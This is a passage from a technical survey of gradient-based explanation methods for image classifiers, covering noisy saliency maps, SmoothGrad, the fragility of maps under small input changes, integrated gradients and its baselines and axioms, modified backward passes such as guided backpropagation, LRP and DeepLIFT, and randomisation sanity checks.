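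Neither remedy guarantees that classifiers with nearly the same predictions have similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency wave to the loss. For example, the term 0.01·sin(1000x) changes the loss by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10.

Logit gradients could be arbitrary, so it is surprising that they often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then highlight whatever makes the image more typical, including features that do not distinguish the class from others. Fur, for example, might raise the logits for both dogs and cats, and so appear in a map for "dog" without helping the network tell the two apart.

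### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps often look like scattered dots, with large scores next to small ones. This may be because the gradient changes rapidly from one input to the next. The dots are not measurement error, because backpropagation calculates the derivatives exactly, apart from rounding.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the input gradients of untrained ReLU networks with one input and 200 units per layer, using 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. Neighbouring values had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

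The gradient is a sum over paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are active for each of two inputs and a quarter are active for both. In each layer, a path active for the first input therefore has a ½ probability of staying active for the second. Across L layers, the two gradients share 1/2ᴸ of their active paths, which is also the correlation between the gradients. With ten layers, the correlation is below 0.001.

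Many modern networks have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. In such networks, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√L if the network also normalises its activations. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input.

These results explain noisy maps only in part. They apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Two almost identical photographs would also activate more of the same units than the theory assumes. The theory also concerns how gradients differ between inputs, whereas the dots are differences between neighbouring pixels in one map. *SmoothGrad* (2017) presents the link between noisy gradients and noisy maps as a conjecture. According to *Training Feature Attribution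 for Vision Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether the noise reflects features that the model has learned or a limitation of the method.

### What SmoothGrad averages and conceals

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times, calculates a gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

(1/n)·Σ ∇S(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

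*Saliency Maps* gives typical settings of about 50 noisy copies and a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. As the number of copies grows, the average gradient approaches the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the average of S over noisy versions of x. SmoothGrad therefore describes a neighbourhood of the input, and σ sets its size.

For the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the slope varies between −9 and 11, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives almost exactly 1. This summarizes the overall trend better but hides how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in x. In the saturation example at x = 2, with σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the SmoothGrad score is about 0.16. The score is no longer zero, but it depends on σ.

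Averaging can also cancel effects with opposite signs. The function |x| has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it, so the average slope around x = 0 is 0, although any change from x = 0 raises the output. Averaging the absolute slopes gives 1. For SmoothGrad, Nielsen and colleagues average saliency maps, which already contain absolute values, while *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* averages signed gradients.

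SmoothGrad maps usually look better than plain gradient maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes them as slightly less precise about the input but clearer and closer to human expectations. In *Saliency Maps*, the plain gradient for a photograph of ramen is hard to read, whereas SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. The eggs and meat are plausible reasons for the label "soup bowl", but no one knows whether the network relied on them.

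### How a map can change while the prediction stays the same

If the input changes from x to x + δ, where δ is small, the output changes by about ∇S·δ and the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. The change in the output can be close to zero even when the change in the gradient is large.

Suppose a model's output is S(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50x₂². Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02) raises the output from 1 to 1.02 and changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The output rises by 2%, but judged by the gradient, x₂ goes from irrelevant to twice as important as x₁. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece, so the gradient changes only by jumping at the borders between pieces.

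Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient. They prove that, for two points p and q on the surface, the change in the gradient's direction is at most

|λ|·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q).

Here, λ is the strongest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The bound applies to networks that replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. The bound becomes useless for a ReLU network, where β would be infinite. The distance along a folded surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look the same may have very different gradients.

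Ghorbani and colleagues made small random changes to the pixels of 512 correctly classified photographs. Fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, even though the predicted class stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. The overall shape of the maps mostly survived, so random noise mainly affects which individual pixels score highest.

Deliberately chosen changes have a much greater effect. Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus of a map from a truck to a cloud above it. Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs so that their maps resembled the map of a different image. They did this with 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The classification never changed, and the network's output typically changed by around 0.001.

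Other explanation methods have the same problem. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that, in tests on handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the predicted probability but considerably changed the explanations. Some of the largest changes occurred with LIME and with occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image to see how the output changes.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct for both the original and the altered image, because the network's sensitivity differs between them. The instability is therefore a property of the network's function, and a method that hid it would be less faithful. But a doctor who examines a scan's gradient map needs an explanation that also holds for an almost identical scan, and the gradient does not provide one.

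Dombrowski and colleagues largely recovered the original maps by calculating them on a copy of the network with softplus units and a β of about 1. For a network with one layer, they prove that this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular, nearly normal noise distribution. The softplus version needs one backward pass instead of SmoothGrad's 10 to 50. However, the map then describes the copy, not the original network that makes the predictions.

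### Training networks to have clearer maps

Another approach is to change the network so that its gradients vary less. Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an image classifier with 100 classes. The standard version was 78.0% accurate, and a version whose training penalised large gradients was 76.6% accurate. The other two were trained to make their logits better or worse measures of how typical an image is, and their accuracies were 72.2% and 74.9% respectively.

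Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels with the lowest gradient scores and measured how much accuracy remained. The second and third versions kept the most accuracy and the fourth kept the least. But a network that tolerates altered images would do well on this test even with a poor map, so they also used the gradients of all four versions to select pixels for the standard network. The gradients of the second and third versions identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

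This second result raises doubts about whether the test measures faithfulness. A map from another network cannot show how the standard network in particular reached its answers, but it can identify pixels that carry little information about the class, which any accurate network can probably do without. The clearer maps may therefore be better descriptions of the data but not of the function.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied *adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered slightly in the way that most increases its error. They also added a block that blurs the activations after the network's first stage. The table shows their results for plain gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (larger photographs).

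| Data and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output-side instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
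| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all the score and 0 if all pixels score the same. Faithfulness is the average drop in the model's output after removing the highest-scoring pixels, so higher values are better. Output-side instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, and lower values are better.

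Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, in a separate test, more stable under random noise in the images, but it also increased output-side instability. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. However, the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training also makes the logits steadier, so the ratio could rise even if the maps changed no more than before. Blurring lowered the instability, but never to the level of standard training.

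Clearer maps were not consistently more faithful. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised sparsity from 0.54 to 0.74 but hardly changed faithfulness. On ImageNette, combining it with blurring raised faithfulness from 0.13 to 0.19, while sparsity stayed almost the same. Each score comes from a different network, so the caution about comparing networks applies here too. The networks with clearer maps were also 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

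Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The students did not know which network had produced each map. The average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for the version with blurring. The averages for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a direct comparison, 58% found the maps from the blurred version easiest to understand, and 15% chose those from standard training. These ratings measure plausibility, and they were lowest for the standard network even though it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two on both datasets.

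## Integrated gradients and the choice of a baseline

A gradient at the input misses any rise in the output that levelled off earlier. *Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, collects gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the output to explain and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the straight line between the two points, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature moves.

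### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. As α grows, each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The kinks of a ReLU network don't affect this result where the line only crosses them, because single points add nothing to an integral.

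The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and a slope of 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its average slope from 0 to 2 is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full output, even though the gradient at x = 2 is zero. With two features, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) rises over the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and each feature gets a score of ½.

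The scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first section's example were also integrated gradients. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the network f returns 0 until the halfway point and then has the gradient (1, −1). The average gradient is therefore (0.5, −0.5), and multiplying it by the changes in the features, 3 and 1, gives the scores.

Because the scores are shares of one total, an analyst can sum them over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, they noticed that several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information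 about pairs.

### Approximating the integral

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over m evenly spaced points on the line, which takes one backward pass per point. With five steps from 0 to 2, the saturated function is evaluated at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only the first two points have a slope of 1, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the score is 0.98.

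Exact scores would add up to F(x) − F(x′), so any gap between the computed sum and this difference reveals an error, even when the true scores are unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this gap and adding steps if it is large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error below 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The check can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the sum. It also tests only the arithmetic, so scores from a badly chosen baseline can still add up correctly.

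### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Any route from the baseline to the input could replace the straight line. For a path γ(α), the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α))·γᵢ′(α) dα,

and the same chain-rule argument shows that these scores are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore tried to show that a few reasonable axioms lead first to such *path methods* and then to the straight line. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, they used three properties:

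- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

They claimed that only path methods satisfy all of these except symmetry, and that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry.

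*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first claim is false. Its proof relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among the people who use it. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so the features' scores must be allowed to be negative. The original theorem covers only averages of monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Without the restriction to non-negative shares, the axioms also allow paths on which features reverse direction.

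For example, suppose F = x₁x₂ and such a path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes straight to (1, 1). The loop gives 1 to x₂ and −1 to x₁, and the straight line gives each of them ½. The final scores of −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂ add up to the output of 1, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output within the square.

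Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom and completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks under a condition on where the paths meet the network's kinks.

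The repaired theorem still allows many methods, including the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, because it averages over paths that change one feature at a time. For F = min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller feature along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, and argue for integrated gradients partly because it takes less computation. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be changed in 10,000! possible orders, and the Shapley value averages over all of them.

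Symmetry does not single out the straight line either. Lundstrom and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Lerma and Lucas found other single paths that satisfy all the axioms. Symmetry applies only to features with equal values, so a method can use a straight line for the input (1, 1) and a curve for (1, 3). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four stronger sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One of them replaces symmetry with the stricter condition of symmetric monotonicity.

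The axioms also do not guarantee stable scores. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1, 1.01), integrated gradients gives x₁ the full output of 1. At (1, 0.99), it gives x₂ the full output of 0.99 and x₁ nothing. The output changes by only 0.01, but all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU and maximum functions can cause such jumps, whereas a limit on how fast the gradient changes also limits how fast the scores change.

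### The baseline is part of the question

All these axioms take the baseline as given, yet the attribution scores depend on it even in a linear model. In the credit score from the previous section, an income of $60,000 contributed 120 points and one year at the current address contributed 5, relative to a baseline of zero. Relative to an average applicant with an income of $50,000 and seven years at their address, income contributes 20 points and time at the address contributes −30. The first pair of attributions explains why the credit score is 125 rather than 0. Someone who wants to know what counted against them needs the second pair, which explains why the credit score is 10 points below average.

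Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope, for example, might also give an output of zero for "elephant", but a map computed from it could show artefacts of that photograph. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. The section on language models covers the problems with the zero vector.

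With a black baseline, however, a black pixel always scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the blind spot of gradient times input remains. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but if a patient's record shows that value, a zero baseline gives blood sugar no share in the predicted risk.

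The table shows the alternatives they compare.

| Baseline | What counts as missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | All differences between pixels | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance: each pixel takes the allowed value farthest from its own | The original value of each pixel | The baseline still shows the outlines of the image |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score low |
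| Uniform noise | All structure | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the image | The exact value of each pixel | With little noise, the baseline still shows the object |
| Training images | Which of the actual images this is | Needs many samples |

Sturmfels and colleagues tested these baselines on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with an average or blurred value and measured how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each map's scores. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly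 better than random maps, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

### Expected gradients

A single random baseline leaves accidental gaps in the map wherever its pixels happen to match the image. *Expected gradients*, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages over many baselines:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))],

where x′ is a random draw from a chosen distribution, usually the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each sample needs only one gradient, because it combines one baseline with one point on the line. The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines, which is the same total that interventional TreeSHAP divides when it uses those cases as its background.

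Averaging scores over baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Suppose that x is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the model returns x². For x = 1, the average baseline is 0 and integrated gradients gives a score of 1. But x is never 0, and the output is 1 for both values of x. Expected gradients uses those two values as baselines and correctly gives an average score of 0. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about climate and weather models, where the average state of the system may never occur.

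The method has drawbacks. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it converges more slowly than integrated gradients for the same number of samples. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), it often overrates irrelevant background. The user must also still choose a baseline distribution. If the noise in a Gaussian baseline is centred on the image, the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ average to zero, so every feature of a linear model gets a score of zero.

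Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes defining an uninformative baseline as the input for which the model's predicted probabilities have the highest entropy, meaning that they are as close to equal as possible. On small artificial tables where the relevant features were known, baselines near this point gave the most accurate scores. The evidence from handwritten digits is weaker, because the "true" map there was a combination of other methods' maps. Nearly equal probabilities also do not guarantee that the input contains no signal, because gradient ascent, which finds the baseline, could produce an input with strong evidence for several classes at once. This would be close to the artefact that Sundararajan and colleagues warn about.

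### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether an explanation changes when only the encoding of the input changes. Their first network classified handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift added to the input and w is a unit's weights, the unit's constant changes from b to b − w·m, so each first-layer unit receives the same total as in the first network. The two networks therefore make the same predictions for corresponding images, with 98.3% accuracy, and have the same gradients.

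Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero nevertheless produced different maps, because 0 stands for black in the first coding and white in the second. Suppose a network with one input pixel computes 2x in the first coding. A white pixel has the value 1 and scores 2 relative to the black baseline. In the second coding, the network computes 2x + 2, and a white pixel has the value 0 and scores 0 because the baseline is also white.

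A baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data passed this test, because it moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, because a single-colour baseline cannot match a shift that varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues also calculated a shift that would make the gradient times input map look like a drawing of a cat. They limited its size so that the digit stayed visible, and a cat still appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with both baselines.

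Tan replies that a fixed baseline of zero makes the comparison unfair and that the baseline should shift with the images. The formula supports this. Adding m to both x and x′ leaves x − x′ unchanged, and the second network has the same gradient at each shifted point on the line as the first network had at the original point. The scores must therefore agree for any shift, including a checkerboard or a cat. Tan reports that they still differed for a cross-shaped shift, but this can only happen if the second network does not compensate exactly for the shift. A convolutional layer, for example, adds the same constant at every position, so it cannot cancel a shift that varies across the image.

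Lundstrom and colleagues state the general principle as an axiom called *affine scale invariance*, which requires the scores to stay the same when the input and baseline are converted to new units and the function is adjusted to match. Converting the baseline from 0 °C to 32 °F therefore resolves the earlier problem with ice-cream sales, because the score is then the same in Fahrenheit as in Celsius.

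The constant-shift test therefore shows that calling a baseline "zero" does not specify which input it represents. It does not show that integrated gradients contradicts itself, although Nielsen and colleagues list the method as failing on input invariance. In practice, software often rescales images before they reach the network, so an analyst who leaves the baseline at its default of zero may not know which colour that is. A strange map of a digit would attract attention, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the same error would be much harder to spot in sound or text.

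### What the straight line crosses

The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through ever brighter versions of the photograph, and the line between two photographs passes through blends of the two. Few such images occur in training, yet the gradients at these images can make up most of the score. In the examples by Sturmfels and colleagues, the output rose steeply while the image was still nearly black and then leveled off, so the largest gradients came from the darkest images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains more generally that the network extrapolates outside the region of the training data, where nothing in training constrains its gradients.

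This can affect the scores. Suppose, for example, that in all actual cases x₂ stays at 0 until x₁ has reached 1, so the data lie on two sides of the unit square. The models x₁x₂ and x₁⁹x₂ agree on all these cases. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the straight line passes through the middle of the square, where there are no data. Integrating along it gives 0.5 to each feature in the first model, but 0.9 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂ in the second. A path along the two sides gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ in both models, because the output rises only while x₂ does.

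A path that follows the data does not always help, however. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁² and that the model returns x₁ + 10(x₁² − x₂). For every actual case, the output equals x₁. But on any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), even one that never leaves the data, x₁ receives an attribution of 11 and x₂ receives −10. Even at a point on the data, each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, and here such a change always leads away from the data.

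### Other paths and their costs

Guided integrated gradients adapts the path to the model by first moving the pixels with the smallest gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) shows a photograph of a flower pot for which this path leaves less noise outside the pot. But because the path depends on the model, the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores, so the method does not satisfy linearity, one of the axioms that justified path methods. It must also compute its steps in sequence because each gradient determines the next move, whereas the points on a straight line are known in advance and software can process them in parallel.

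*Blur integrated gradients* starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Manifold integrated gradients*, published in 2024, follows the shortest route along a curved surface that is meant to contain the realistic inputs. According to *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025), this keeps the explanation within the data distribution. That is true only to the extent that the surface is accurate. The surface has to be learned from data, so errors in this second model can affect the explanation of the first. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also uses shortest routes but measures distance differently, so choosing the shortest route does not by itself determine the path. In graphs, where there are no straight lines, several routes can be equally short.

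Other methods keep the path but change how much each part of it counts. *Integrated decision gradients* gives more weight to the part where the output changes fastest. IDGI weights contributions by the squared gradient, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) says it is less noisy than the original method.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) allows a direct comparison between changing the path and changing the baseline. Its path introduces an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. The test used 500 photographs and the DiffID measure, which gives a map a higher score if revealing its top pixels quickly raises the network's confidence and deleting them quickly lowers it.

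| Path | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Coarse to fine | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

In its developers' own tests, the new path scored higher than the straight line with every baseline, and its scores varied less between baselines. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the new path more than doubled the score, but with a blurred baseline it added only 0.01. Replacing zero with a blurred copy raised the straight line's score by 0.15.

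## Modified backward passes and the randomisation test

Integrated gradients averages ordinary derivatives over many inputs, while other methods make only one backward pass and replace the derivative with a different rule. Their maps are often much clearer than gradient maps and trace the outline of the object. But, as with gradient times input, the outline may come from the photograph instead of the network. Researchers have tested these methods by destroying what a network has learned and checking whether the maps change.

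### Rules that replace the derivative

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of two earlier ReLU units. If a₁ is 3 and a₂ is 1, the unit outputs 2, and its derivatives are 1 and −1.

*Guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, removes negative signals at every ReLU. Let z be a unit's input on the forward pass and r the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes r on if z is positive. The older DeconvNet passes it on if r is positive, and guided backpropagation does so only if both are positive. In the example, the signal of 1 for a₁ stays the same and the signal of −1 for a₂ becomes 0. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the aim is to block signals that decrease the activation the analyst wants to visualise.

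The rule can also block evidence in favour of a class, because an input can raise the output through two negative weights in a row. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 at x = 0.5, but the backward signal reaching its ReLU is −1, so the guided score is 0. The formula x − ReLU(x − 1) describes the same function but gets a guided score of 1, so guided backpropagation is not implementation invariant.

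*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), by Bach and colleagues, passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. Each unit k divides its relevance Rₖ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ]·Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the output of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k. In the example, the contributions of 3 and −1 add up to 2, which is also the relevance to divide, so a₁ gets 3 and a₂ gets −1. If the units add no constants, the total stays the same from layer to layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that this basic rule then gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the maps are just as noisy.

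A variant of LRP weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, where α − β = 1. Setting β to 0 preserves the total relevance but discards the negative contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses this setting in most layers. The section on language models covers relevance propagation for transformers.

*DeepLIFT* compares the output with its value at a baseline and divides the difference among the inputs. Suppose a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 2 at the baseline, so the unit receives −2 and outputs 0. For the actual input, it receives 2 and outputs 2. Its input has risen by 4 and its output by 2, and DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the output change to the input change, ½, in place of the derivative. The rise of 3 in a₁ gets a score of 1.5. The fall of 1 in a₂ gets a positive score, 0.5, because it helped to raise the output.

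| Rule | Score of a₁ | Score of a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

*Grad-CAM* uses ordinary derivatives but stops at the last convolutional layer, whose channels each hold a grid of activations. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid, multiplies the channel's activations by this average, adds up the channels and sets negative sums to zero. For example, suppose two channels have activations (4, 0) and (1, 3) at two positions, and average gradients of 0.5 and −1. The sums are 1 and −3, so the map is (1, 0). The map omits evidence against the class, and its values don't add up to the class score. It is coarse because the last grid in a standard network such as ResNet-50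 has only 7 × 7 positions. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds detail by multiplying this map by the guided backpropagation map.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained model. They proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the model has learned.

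The first test replaces the learned weights with random ones. Its cascading form randomises the layers in turn, from the output layer down, until the whole network is random, and compares the map with the original at every step. Another form randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that explains how images relate to their labels should produce a different map for it than for a network trained on the true labels.

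Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured how similar two maps were by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without signs. For photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a measure of edge directions. All of these measures were close to zero between gradient maps and random noise.

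Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were randomised. In one example, the guided map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was almost indistinguishable from the map for a completely random network. Training on shuffled labels visibly changed the guided maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

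The first of these findings needs a correction. Sixt and colleagues found and confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. In their own tests, the maps stayed the same when the last layer was randomised. The maps therefore depend on some of the learned weights, but not on those in the later layers.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights. The rank correlation of the unsigned scores stayed high, but that of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The similarity again comes from multiplying by the input, which gives black pixels a score of zero, so even two unrelated gradients produce maps that agree on most of a picture of a digit. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by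 multiplying images by random numbers, which left the image structure visible. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in a reply that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the signs.

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units whose inputs include that pixel are active. In a uniform area, these units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same at each pixel. Edges stand out because they produce a different pattern of active units.

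### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided maps look so clear. Suppose a network has one layer of random filters wᵢ, and each filter's output enters the class score with a random weight vᵢ. For an image patch y, the guided map is proportional to

Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0)·wᵢ·1[wᵢ·y > 0].

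The last factor keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, those pointing less than 90° away from it. These filters are equally likely to lean to any side, so their components perpendicular to the patch cancel on average and the component along y remains. With enough filters, the sum reproduces the patch, and all the patches together reproduce the image. The class has no influence on the result. The ordinary gradient uses vᵢ instead of max(vᵢ, 0), so positive and negative terms cancel and leave only noise.

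Small filters make the reconstruction easier because they have fewer components to average. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer guided map than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though the fully connected network used a smaller image.

With a trained network, the guided map recovers only part of the image. The network's first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues found this in VGG-16, a 16-layer network for photographs. Loading more of its trained convolutional layers removed more patches from the guided map, but using trained rather than random weights in the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified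 it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

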